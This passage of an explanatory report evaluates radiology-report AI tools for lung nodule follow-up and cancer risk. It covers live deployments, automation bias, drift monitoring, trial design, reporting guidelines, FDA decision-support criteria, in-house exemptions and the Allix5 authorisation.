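There is more evidence from live use for tools that extract follow-up recommendations from radiology reports. These tools do not predict risk, but like risk scores, they depend on the report arriving, the software reading it and a busy clinician responding.

Northwestern Medicine has run such a system since December 2020. When a radiologist signs a report, the software looks for lung findings that need follow-up. If it finds one, it alerts the doctor who ordered the scan within three minutes, showing the relevant text and a link for ordering the next test. The patient receives a letter after seven days. If the doctor has not responded after 21 days, a team of nurses takes over the case.

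The share of reports flagged varied greatly with the type of scan. The system flagged 1.1% of reports on portable chest X-rays and 33% of reports on chest CT scans without contrast. Across the ten kinds of examination that Northwestern lists, it flagged 26,118 of 459,972 reports, or 5.7%.

The hospital then found that only 16.9% of doctors acknowledged the alert, with 4,978 acknowledgements recorded. In 28% of these, the doctor ordered lung follow-up, in 20% the doctor postponed the decision, and in 18% the doctor said an oncologist was already managing the patient. If the 16.9% is instead a share of alerts, there were about 29,500 alerts, and roughly one in 21 led to a lung follow-up order through the system.

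The true effect was probably larger, because some doctors ordered the scan in their usual way, which the system did not track, and the link's wording may have suggested that they didn't need to respond if the patient needed no scan. Northwestern did not require a response, because doctors who already receive too many alerts start to ignore them. Tests on stored reports could not have revealed these problems, or some physicians' objection that the software was making decisions for their patients, which led the team to reword the message.

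The system originally covered adrenal findings too, but Northwestern suspended those alerts in February 2021, after only two months, because there were too many false positives. The team blames its test data, to which it had deliberately added reports likely to contain findings. But even in those data, most adrenal alerts would have been false despite a specificity of 98.5%, because only 123 of the 10,916 reports had an adrenal finding. With a sensitivity of 57%, the software would have flagged about 70 true findings and 160 false ones, a PPV of about 30%.

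Live use also led to a better lung model. On the same test reports, the new model raised specificity from 90.2% to 99.5% but lowered sensitivity slightly, from 84.6% to 82.2%. Among the 9,182 reports without a lung finding, that would cut false alarms from about 900 to about 46. A hospital might well accept a few more missed findings for that reduction, particularly if doctors then took the remaining alerts more seriously.

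Radiology Business, a trade publication, describes a later evaluation of the Northwestern system that covered 13 months and more than 570,000 imaging studies. Northwestern's own account gives counts of alerts and orders with no comparison group, so it does not show whether the system led to earlier cancer diagnoses or fewer deaths.

Parkland Health in Dallas compared its new language model with its existing template system, according to Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging*. The hospital had relied on radiologists to mark follow-up recommendations with a template, while the new model reads the radiologist's impression. The team tested the model on 10,000 notes, then on another three months of data with 120,000 imaging studies. It identified 97% of recommendations and correctly flagged 513 cases, compared with 83 for the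 template system. It was also 94% accurate on the timing and type of the next examination and the diagnosis that prompted it.

The 513 cases would be 5% of the 10,000 notes but only 0.4% of the 120,000 studies, so the comparison probably comes from the smaller sample. The comparison is good evidence that the old method missed most recommendations. The report mentions that staff scheduled more scans, but it gives no figure for completed scans and no patient outcomes.

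A study of a commercial tool at another hospital followed patients a little further. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules* describes how a specialist reviewed each flagged CT report two weeks after the scan, to see whether anyone had arranged proper follow-up. The study's results show how quickly the numbers shrink:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
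| Reports processed | 76,507 |
| Clinically significant nodules | 389 |
| Nodules without proper follow-up at two weeks | 117 |
| Extra appointments | 43 |
| Procedures | 3 |

The study's conclusion that clinicians would otherwise have missed the 117 nodules is too strong, because two weeks is a short time. Some doctors would have arranged follow-up later without a reminder, and a comparison group would have shown how many.

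A study of NYU's four-hospital system, covered in Radiology Business's *Structured reporting not significantly associated with receiving proper incidental lung nodule follow-up*, found that many patients with nodules missed their follow-up even when the report clearly recommended it. Finding the recommendation therefore doesn't ensure follow-up, and even an accurate risk score for the same patients might not lead to it.

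### Drafted reports and automation bias

Northwestern's main study of AI-drafted X-ray reports is useful evidence on how software changes clinical work, although the software is not a risk tool. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 examinations that radiologists reported using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the software. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds, but given the margin of error, the saving could be anything from about 8 to 51 seconds. The team found no evidence of a similar change among radiologists who did not use the drafts.

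The study was not randomised, and radiologists had to select the draft template, so they may have used it more often for straightforward images. It measured time and report quality, not patients' health.

Faster reporting could come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong. The Northwestern results are fairly reassuring on this. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started as drafts, reviewed 800 reports and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. But the review included only 400 assisted reports, so if the drafts caused one extra serious error in every 200 reports, reviewers would have seen about two extra errors, too few to notice.

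An experiment with deliberate errors can measure automation bias much better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the system's suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
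|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect somewhat, but even the most experienced group did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be larger or smaller for a risk score, because a clinician cannot check it against an image on the screen. That could make clinicians more sceptical of the score, or leave them with no way to correct it when it is wrong.

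For the invented lung cancer tool, the main risk is false reassurance. The tool gives low scores to nine patients in every 1,000 who will have a lung cancer diagnosis within the year. If a doctor cancels a follow-up scan that the radiologist recommended for one of these patients because of the low score, the tool has made that patient's care worse. Its sensitivity and AUROC would not measure this harm. A hospital could check for it by comparing how often doctors cancel recommended scans after low scores in live use with the rate during the silent trial.

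### Monitoring for drift

Drift is dataset shift that develops while a tool is in use. NYUTron's accuracy fluctuated from month to month, and Jiang and colleagues (2023) recommended continuous supervision. Northwestern uses a dashboard that combines the software's predictions with doctors' responses, and staff review predictions by hand to find errors. Regulators may expect a monitoring plan for tools that count as medical devices.

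A simple monitoring rule needs an expected number and limits on how far results may stray from it by chance. Suppose the invented lung cancer tool scores 1,000 new patients a month and normally flags 100 of them. The standard deviation of the monthly count is:

√(1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 9.5

A common rule in industrial quality control is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations from the expected one. Here, that means fewer than 72 flags or more than 128. The table's limits for other checks are calculated the same way, assuming that 2% of reports normally lack an impression section and using the Danish cancer rates from the original example.

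| Check | Expected | Acceptable range | Delay before the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports without an impression, per month | 20 | up to 33 | None |
| Flagged patients, per month | 100 | 72 to 128 | None |
| Cancers within three months, per quarter's patients | 66 | 42 to 90 | Three months |
| Cancers within a year, per quarter's patients | 108 | 78 to 138 | One year |

Suppose a new template moves the radiologist's recommendation into a separate field that the tool does not receive, and flags fall to 65 a month. The second check would reveal the problem at the end of the first month. A hospital that monitored only one-year cancer diagnoses would learn of it more than a year later.

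The early checks cannot replace the late ones, because a tool can flag the usual number of patients and still flag the wrong ones. For the last check, the hospital should use the sum of the predicted risks for that quarter's patients instead of the fixed figure of 108. Otherwise, a harmless change in the mix of patients would look like a fault in the tool.

Wide limits also miss gradual change. A fall from 100 to 85 flags would usually stay within the limits, so the hospital needs a second rule, such as investigating after eight consecutive months below 100. If nothing has changed, the chance that any given run of eight months will all be below 100 is about one in 256.

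An enterprise should also monitor each hospital and patient group separately. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analysed a readmission model by hospital, insurance type, race, age and number of other illnesses. Small numbers make such monitoring difficult. A hospital with 100 of the 1,000 monthly patients would expect 10 flags, with an acceptable range of 1 to 19. Its flags could fall by half and still be within that range, so it would have to combine many months of data to detect such a fall.

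### Randomised trials

Randomised trials of report-based alerts or risk scores appear to be rare. Some hospitals compare results before and after they introduce a system. *The FIND Program* (Zaki-Metias, MacLean and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 patients from before a reporting and tracking programme began with 1,000 from a year after. Such a comparison is better than none, but new staff, new guidelines or a publicity campaign in the same period could also change follow-up rates.

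The nearest randomised evidence is a trial at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, although it did not use radiology reports. From May to December 2022, Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) randomised 9,959 low-risk patients to usual care or to a post-discharge programme that included a medicines review, help with booking a primary care visit and weekly calls for 30 days. The trial was part of an effort to use machine learning to decide who should receive this help.

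Readmissions were 7.7% with the programme and 8.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the two groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with anything from 1.6 percentage points fewer readmissions to 0.6 more. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions fell significantly as the trial began and stayed low, but this comparison over time was not randomised.

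Even with nearly 10,000 patients, the trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. A trial would need about 46,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 8.2% to 7.7%. This trial also tested extra care for selected patients, but did not compare selection by an algorithm with selection by doctors. A hospital would need that comparison before buying a risk tool.

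A trial of the invented lung cancer tool would face similar problems. The tool flags 100 of every 1,000 patients with nodules, and 27 of those 100 have lung cancer. If doctors currently find half of these cancers at a late stage, and showing them the score would reduce this to 40%, late-stage cancers would fall from 13.5 to 10.8 per 100 flagged patients. Detecting that difference would take about 2,300 flagged patients in each group, and finding them would mean running the tool on roughly 46,000 patients with nodules.

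A trial should count late-stage cancers per patient, not the percentage of cancers found early. Testing flagged patients more would find extra slow-growing tumours, which would raise that percentage even if they would never have caused harm. If the same doctor sees patients in both groups, alerts about some patients may change how the doctor treats the rest. Randomising whole clinics avoids this but requires more patients.

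Smaller trials can still be useful, for example to test whether an alert increases the share of patients who complete a recommended scan. Northwestern could have tested this by delaying the alert for a random half of doctors when it introduced the system. A phased introduction allows a similar comparison, since some clinics have to wait anyway.

### What studies should report

The DECIDE-AI guideline (2022) covers the reporting of early clinical evaluations, in which a few clinicians start using a tool on real patients. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials to cover AI tools.

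The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Under the guideline, authors should describe both the patients and the clinicians who used the tool, including how much training the clinicians had. Authors should also report how the tool fitted into clinical work, how often clinicians followed its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone changed the tool during the study. Northwestern's account of its follow-up system covers many of these points, including the low response rate and the suspended adrenal alerts. NYUTron's live test did not study how clinicians responded, so it provides little evidence about users.

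CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general CONSORT guideline. Authors should name the version of the algorithm, explain how they obtained its input and handled poor or missing data, and describe how the output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse the tool's errors or explain why they did not. In a trial of a report-based tool, they should therefore state what happened to patients whose reports arrived after the score was due. Leaving those patients out will make the tool look better than it would in normal use, where they still need a decision.

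Like TRIPOD+AI, both guidelines improve disclosure but do not guarantee a sound method. For example, a trial could follow every item in CONSORT-AI and measure only whether doctors clicked on an alert. Cabello (2025) reviewed tools for assessing AI research and found many reporting guides but only a few instruments for judging risk of bias.

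## When the law treats a report-based tool as a medical device

A hospital may be able to start using a report-based risk tool without asking any regulator. In the United States, this depends mainly on what the tool reads and what it shows the clinician, and much less on its accuracy. The legal definition of a medical device includes software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from that definition, including decision support for clinicians that meets four criteria.

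FDA has changed its interpretation of the criteria, although the criteria are the same. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists drafts from 2017 and 2019 and a final version from September 2022. FDA replaced that version on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new one with a minor correction on January 29. The current document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding on FDA or developers, but it is the best available guide to which tools FDA will regulate.

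### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria to count as non-device decision support. The table applies them to the invented lung cancer tool.

| Criterion | What the law requires | The invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excluded inputs | The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor | Meets it, because the tool reads only text |
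| 2. Permitted inputs | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Probably meets it |
| 3. Output | It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional | Fails on FDA's reading, but FDA probably would not enforce device rules for this reason alone |
| 4. Basis | The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it | Depends on what the developer discloses |

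### Reports count as information, scans do not

FDA's examples of medical information include "the report from a radiology study", such as one describing a suspicious breast lesion. Software that measures or locates a nodule on the scan itself analyses an image, so it remains a device. Adding the CT images to the invented tool would therefore make it a device, even if nearly all its predictive power came from the text. Likewise, the version of Yang and colleagues' lung cancer model that uses X-ray images would be a device in the United States, while the report-only version might not be.

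A text tool may also use results from another device. FDA accepts a summary of the output of legally marketed image-reading software, such as the number of spots it marked on a scan. But the agency generally counts device results as medical information only when people use the device in line with its labelling. If unauthorised software drafted the findings section and no radiologist checked it, a risk tool that read the draft would be in a much weaker legal position than one that read a radiologist's signed report.

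Software that analyzes repeated measurements can also fail criterion 1, because FDA treats a series of them as a "pattern", which the criterion excludes. One of FDA's examples is software that estimates the size of a heart attack from blood tests taken over 24 hours. A tool that tracks a nodule's growth across several reports, for example from 6 mm in March to 9 mm in September, probably still meets the criterion, because FDA says that separate measurements at individual clinical visits generally do not form a pattern.

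Under Criterion 2, FDA wants accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, to show that each piece of information is relevant to the patient's care. Nodule size easily meets this test. But a language model receives the whole report and may learn from a template name or a mention of "outside films", though no guideline connects either with cancer. FDA does not explain whether it would judge the report as a whole or each detail the model uses.

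One of FDA's examples suggests that it would judge the report as a whole. The example is a tool that applies an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases to mammography findings and other record data. FDA classes the tool as a device only because it fails criterion 4, and tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it is not described as failing. So learning from data does not by itself seem to make a tool fail criterion 2.

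### Lists, scores and flags

Criterion 3 depends on the form of the output. FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, as long as the software is not meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. In one example, software uses a patient's age and sex and a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures in the neck to list possible next steps, such as regular bone scans, weight-bearing exercise or referral to a specialist. This software is not a device if the clinician can also review the basis for the list. A version of the lung cancer tool that listed a repeat CT, a PET scan, a biopsy and a referral would also meet criterion 3.

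Software fails the criterion if it gives a single specific output. Under the 2022 guidance, software failed if it "identifies a risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). According to MedTech Dive, that guidance brought several risk-scoring tools under FDA oversight, including software that predicts sepsis or stroke.

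The 2026 guidance drops that statement, but FDA has not accepted that risk scores meet the criterion. It offers enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. When someone asked at a public briefing in March 2026 how this applies to a single risk score, the answer was that discretion applies where "providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate" (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026).

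FDA's examples show where it draws the lines:

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists follow-up options from a report of low bone density | Not a device if criterion 4 is met | Offers several options |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and adds one diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines | Enforcement discretion | One appropriate output, which a clinician finalises |
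| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion | Accepted inputs and time to think |
| Makes the same prediction but adds genetic variants without established relevance | Device | Fails criteria 1 and 2 |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | Fails criterion 4, because the decision is urgent |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion | Supports planning before surgery |
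| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Enforcement discretion | A clinician reviews the recommendation |
| Uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should move to a major centre | Device | Fails criteria 3 and 4 |

The lung transplant and back pain examples are the most useful comparisons for the invented tool. The first is a one-year risk estimate, and the second can send a patient to a specialist, much as the tool's flag sends a patient to a lung clinic. The phrase "only one option is clinically appropriate" does not fit a lung nodule well, because doctors often have several reasonable next steps. It fits back pain poorly for the same reason, so FDA seems to apply it loosely.

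The stroke example shows that a tool can be a device even if it never processes an image. FDA also classes software as a device if it uses record data to detect sepsis and raises an alarm. But neither an alert nor use in intensive care automatically makes software a device. Officials at the briefing said the classification depends on whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the recommendation.

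Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA gives no cut-off for how far ahead a tool must predict. In its examples, FDA rejects a 24-hour prediction and allows a 90-day one, but its officials added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still pass. A 30-day readmission score such as NYUTron's falls between the two examples. It would have a reasonable case for passing if staff had a day or two to arrange extra care, but a much weaker one if they had to decide within minutes whether to let the patient leave.

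All of this assumes the user is a health professional. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers does not meet criterion 3. A hospital that showed the hypothetical tool's advice in its patient portal would therefore have to consult FDA's other software policies.

Enforcement discretion and non-device status have the same practical result for now, but software under enforcement discretion is still legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need. A hospital that displays a list of options therefore has a more secure legal position than one that displays a probability, even if the same model produces both.

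### What the developer must disclose

Enforcement discretion applies to a risk score only if the score meets criterion 4, so this criterion will probably decide the status of most report-based risk tools. FDA recommends disclosing several kinds of information in the software or its labelling. The developer of the invented tool might write:

| FDA's recommendation | Possible disclosure for the invented tool |
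|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Estimates one-year lung cancer risk for doctors who manage adults with a nodule on chest CT and no earlier lung cancer |
| Inputs and their quality | Reads the full signed report; unreliable if the impression section is missing |
| General method | A language model trained to predict recorded diagnoses |
| Data behind the tool | Reports from one health enterprise, broken down by hospital, sex and ethnicity |
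| Validation results | Sensitivity 75% and PPV 27% in held-out patients from the same enterprise; no test elsewhere |
| Information about this patient | The findings that most affected the score, and a warning that no earlier scan was available |

The data description should let clinicians judge whether the patients resemble their own, so FDA mentions collection sites, relevant subgroups and whether developers kept the development and validation data independent. The validation results should help clinicians see where the tool might perform badly, including in untested groups. FDA's recommendations apply even to complex or proprietary software, although a developer may use another approach that lets the clinician review the basis for the software's output.

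FDA classes the mammography tool as a device even though it lists follow-up options, nobody needs to act on them urgently, and its training data came from ten clinical sites. There are three reasons. The developer does not make clear which information the tool takes from the record or the radiologist's report. It does not say how the cases were distributed across sites, breast density or ethnicity, or whether the validation data were independent. It also does not tell the clinician which variables influenced the recommendation.

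Under this approach, a single-site tool with full documentation could escape regulation, even though a ten-site tool with poor documentation is a device. FDA sets no minimum number of sites, AUROC or PPV for criterion 4. Disclosing that a tool had not been tested elsewhere would be acceptable if it was true and clinicians could understand it. The disclosure would be useful to a careful reader, but it would not replace the missing test.

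Gonzalez and Newberger read the 2026 guidance as recommending less detail than the 2022 version. FDA now suggests a summary suited to the user and warns against information overload. They welcome the change as good for companies that want to protect their technology. A busy clinician may also prefer a short summary, but a hospital would need much more detail to look for label leakage or check how the developers defined the outcome.

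FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a tool's recommendations. At the March briefing, officials said they had no specific tests to recommend, though FDA might ask for such evidence if it doubted that a tool met the criterion.

### Scores whose reasoning a clinician cannot follow

Suppose the invented tool gives a patient a 22% risk, and the screen shows that "14 mm", "spiculated" (spiky at the edges) and "emphysema" raised the score most. The clinician can check each finding in the report and knows why it matters, but cannot retrace how the model combined them or rule out that a local template also raised the score. A list of influential words only approximately explains what a language model has calculated.

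It is unclear whether this is enough for criterion 4. On a strict reading, clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation only if they can follow the reasoning from the findings to the score. They can do this with a simple points system but not with a model that has millions of parameters. FDA gives the strict reading some support by saying that a clear understanding of how the logic was applied to the patient helps clinicians understand the basis.

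On a looser reading, clinicians need enough information to disagree sensibly. FDA's example of a chronic lung disease tool, which uses a patient's age and daily steps to list follow-up options, supports this reading. The tool meets criterion 4 because the developer summarises the method in plain language, shows the patient's results beside those of similar patients and points out problems such as days with missing data. The lung cancer tool could similarly show how many patients with comparable nodules were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

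The looser reading seems closer to the 2026 guidance. At the March briefing, officials said software using a large language model may meet criterion 4 if it "can sufficiently enable" independent review. But FDA does not describe a language model that meets the criterion, even in its three detailed examples of software that does. A developer who wants more certainty can ask the agency about a particular product.

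In practice, the law tends to favour extraction tools over prediction tools. If software finds a 7 mm nodule in a report and matches it to a published guideline, the clinician can read both and check the match. FDA lists matching patient information from reports to clinical guidelines among its examples of functions that meet criterion 3.

Policy on language models is still developing. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, review them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. That guidance could affect report-based tools that fail criterion 4, but it would not alone determine which tools fail.

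### Tools that a US hospital builds for itself

The four criteria apply no matter who builds the software. A hospital that makes a tool only for its own patients may have another way to avoid FDA requirements, but lawyers disagree about how far it extends.

Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who creates an app for recording patients' heart signals. The doctor may use it with patients, and let colleagues in the same group practice (including a telehealth network) use it, without registering, listing the app with FDA or submitting it for review first. The exemption ends if the doctor promotes the app for general use by other physicians.

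It is much less clear whether a health enterprise with ten hospitals and a team of data scientists counts as a practitioner. Thompson and Snyder (2023), in *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, argue that it generally does not. In their view, FDA leaves individual doctors alone because state medical boards already oversee medical practice. Those boards are not set up to review software written by a hospital's engineers, and some states do not allow hospitals to employ physicians. Nearly all clinical software involves advice from doctors, so such advice cannot be enough to exempt it.

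Thompson and Snyder also point to cases in which FDA has treated hospitals as manufacturers. In a 2011 rule, it did so for hospitals that develop their own software to transfer or store data from medical devices, and it has also regulated hospitals that clean and reuse single-use devices. They also cite FDA's long-standing claim of authority over diagnostic tests that a laboratory designs and uses itself, but that example became weaker in March 2025, when a federal court in Texas struck down FDA's rule for regulating those tests. Hospitals could try to rely on that decision, although laboratories, unlike hospital software teams, have a separate federal system of oversight.

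Unlike Thompson and Snyder, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes internally developed models as often outside FDA's jurisdiction. That may be accurate in practice, but FDA has not stated a general exemption for hospitals. Its written example covers a doctor and a group practice, and a large enterprise that relies on that example is taking a legal risk.

The dispute may not matter for the hypothetical lung cancer tool, because good disclosure could bring the tool under enforcement discretion whoever made it. It matters much more for a sepsis or stroke alarm, because a hospital that builds one has the same duties as a company that sells one if the practitioner exemption does not apply.

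FDA also exempts people from registration if they make software solely for research, teaching or analysis and do not distribute it commercially. Its rules on investigational devices can still apply to the research. A hospital could therefore develop the tool and run a silent trial without registering as a manufacturer, then face the question of whether the tool is a medical device when it wants to use the scores in ordinary care.

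### In-house tools in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU defines medical devices more broadly. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for the "prediction" or "prognosis" of disease and has no equivalent of the four US criteria. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses could be a medical device, even though it did not act on the body. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction warnings among its examples of non-device decision support. A report-based risk tool that is not regulated as a device in the United States would probably still be one in the EU.

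However, the EU has a written exemption for hospitals. Under Article 5(5) of the regulation, a health institution can make a device and use it on its own patients without the certification that a commercial product would need. The device must still meet the relevant general safety and performance requirements, and the institution must meet several conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
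- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It documents the device's purpose, design and performance in enough detail for the national authority to check them.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety or performance requirement the device does not fully meet.
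- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The exemption does not cover industrial-scale manufacture. National authorities can ask for information and inspect the institution, and member states can restrict the types of device institutions may make.

The condition about equivalent devices could be hard for the invented tool to meet. If a company sold a certified lung nodule tool, the hospital would have to explain why that tool was not good enough for its patients. The best evidence would be a validation of both tools at the hospital, which might show that the commercial one greatly overestimated risk. Without such a test, a general claim that local models are better would be weak, because a model trained on one hospital's small archive can easily do worse than a product built from many archives.

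Under the ban on transfers, a large group that runs its hospitals as separate legal entities cannot simply transfer a tool built at one hospital to the others, even if they share a record system. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the in-house rules more flexible, for example by allowing transfers when public health or patient safety justifies them.

In Great Britain, the main rules are the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU law. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has generally treated a device that a hospital makes for its own patients as not placed on the market, so the hospital does not need the marking required for commercial devices. This gives hospitals more freedom than the EU's conditions do. The exemption applies only while the device stays within one legal entity, so an NHS trust (the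 public body that runs a group of hospitals) could lose it by passing a tool to another trust. In 2022, the government said it planned to add requirements for devices made in-house. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, including Article 5(5).

NHS organisations in England also have to assess clinical risks before they deploy health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. The hospital does this assessment itself, so the assessment provides some protection but isn't an outside review.

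### Useful freedom or missing review?

Critics of FDA's 2022 approach argue that it made software worse. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* describes how electronic records vendors deliberately left out analytical features that could have triggered an expensive and uncertain review. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* adds that developers avoid showing specific probabilities for the same reason. Both organisations generally favour lighter regulation, but the objection is a good one. A clinician can compare a 22% risk with a threshold, and a hospital can check whether such estimates are well calibrated. A vague warning that a patient "may need follow-up" is harder to use and much harder to test.

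Full device regulation could also discourage hospitals from adapting tools to their own patients. A small hospital would be unlikely to prepare a regulatory submission for a model used for a few hundred patients a year. The tuning of Epic's second sepsis model and the differences in cancer rates between hospitals suggest local adjustment can be valuable.

In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter, a radiology AI researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, as saying that the new position on report summaries "opens the door for many LLM use cases". Lotter also warns that clinicians may miss a wrong recommendation, and that a risk calculator could have a software fault or perform too poorly. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also worry about risk scores that nobody has properly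 validated. They note that FDA issued the 2026 guidance without asking for public comment beforehand, which is unusual for changes of this size.

The case for more review is stronger when several safeguards are missing at once. Federal health IT rules have required suppliers of certified electronic records to disclose basic facts about their predictive tools. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes these 31 disclosure items as helpful for screening and evaluating models. But according to HIT Consultant (2025), the rules do not cover tools that a hospital develops itself. A hospital that builds its own tool may have no outside body asking how it chose its patients or defined the outcome. The Regulatory Review warns that removing the disclosure rules would also leave a gap for suppliers' products.

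The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring excluded software back under device law, after a comment period, if the Secretary finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This power could stop a dangerous type of product, but it is a slow way to deal with a poorly calibrated tool at one hospital, and someone would first have to notice the harm.

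If a tool is used only in the health system that built it, the lack of external validation matters less than the risk that only its developers check it. They could accept unreliable diagnosis codes or miss a fall in accuracy, with no buyer to challenge them. The risk grows if the health system later buys another hospital and starts using the tool there without testing it again.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The models would be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan. The EU's in-house exemption is somewhat similar. It replaces certification with documentation, a public declaration and the possibility of inspection.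 Similar US rules could require hospitals to publish their local validation results, which would cost far less than a full device submission. But rules covering only academic centres would miss large non-academic health systems that build similar tools with fewer researchers to check them.

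## What evidence regulators ask for before authorising a tool

A developer normally needs FDA's authorisation before selling a risk tool that is a medical device, unless FDA exercises enforcement discretion. Moderate-risk software has two main routes to authorisation. In a 510(k) submission, the developer shows that the tool is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In a De Novo request, the developer asks FDA to establish a new device type. FDA then sets conditions, called special controls, that later tools of the same type must also meet.

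The public summaries of these decisions show what evidence FDA has accepted. The risk tools described below all analyse images, so the decisions on them are only an indirect guide to how FDA would treat a tool that analyses reports.

### The first image-based breast cancer risk tool

On May 30, 2025, after a 266-day review, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Allix5, which Clairity sells as Clairity Breast. The software estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Allix5*, Clairity trained the software on exams from 22 clinical sites and tested it on 77,511 exams from 44,112 patients at five other sites in Georgia, Texas and California.

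The five test sites belong to only three groups: Emory, Solis Mammography and UC Davis. The summary does not name the training sites, so some may belong to the same groups.

Biopsies confirmed cancer within five years of 1,723 of the exams, between 120 and 730 at each site. Some women had several exams in the test set, so probably fewer than 1,723 women had cancer.

When a woman had no later mammogram to show that she was still free of cancer, Clairity treated her outcome as uncertain instead of assuming she was healthy. A simple count gives a cancer rate of 2.2%, while estimates adjusted for this uncertainty average about 3.2%. A health system that counts every patient without a recorded diagnosis as healthy could underestimate risk by a similar amount.

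Clairity set its criteria for success in advance. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for AUROC had to be at least 0.64, a goal based on the performance of traditional risk models. The tool's AUROC was 0.70, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.72. To test calibration, Clairity divided the exams into ten groups by predicted risk and found that the gaps between predicted and observed rates were, on average, within the agreed limits.

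### Cancers that were already there

FDA also looked at the results without "current cancers", to separate prediction from detection. A current cancer was one that a biopsy confirmed within 90 days of a mammogram that the radiologist had marked for further attention. These cancers accounted for 439 exams, less than 1% of the total but about a quarter of those followed by cancer.

| | All exams | Without current cancers |
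|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average predicted risk in the highest-risk tenth | 9.05% | 8.65% |
| Observed risk in the highest-risk tenth | 9.19% | 5.73% |

In the highest-risk tenth, calibration looked almost perfect only because the test included current cancers. Without them, the tool overestimated risk in this group by about half. It still passed the overall calibration test, which averages across the ten groups.

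FDA accepted this overestimate because guidelines typically recommend extra screening or prevention at a much lower five-year risk, such as 1.7% or 3%. A woman with a true risk of 5.7% would receive much the same care even if the tool showed 8.7%. FDA still required a warning that scores above 5% need caution.

The same check would be harder for the invented lung cancer tool to pass. In the Danish data, doctors diagnosed about three-fifths of the first year's cancers within three months of finding the nodule. If the FDA asked for results without those patients, the developers would lose most of the cancers in their test set and might need a much larger one.

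### Results by patient group

The FDA's summary also gives results for patient subgroups. In this table, calibration "shown" means the test gave good evidence that the errors were within the agreed limits.

| Patients | AUROC, all exams | AUROC without current cancers | Calibration shown without current cancers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.73 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Black | 0.67 | 0.63 | No |
| Asian | 0.72 | 0.69 | No |
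| Hispanic | 0.70 | 0.67 | No |
| Under 50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | No |
| 50 to 64 | 0.69 | 0.65 | No |
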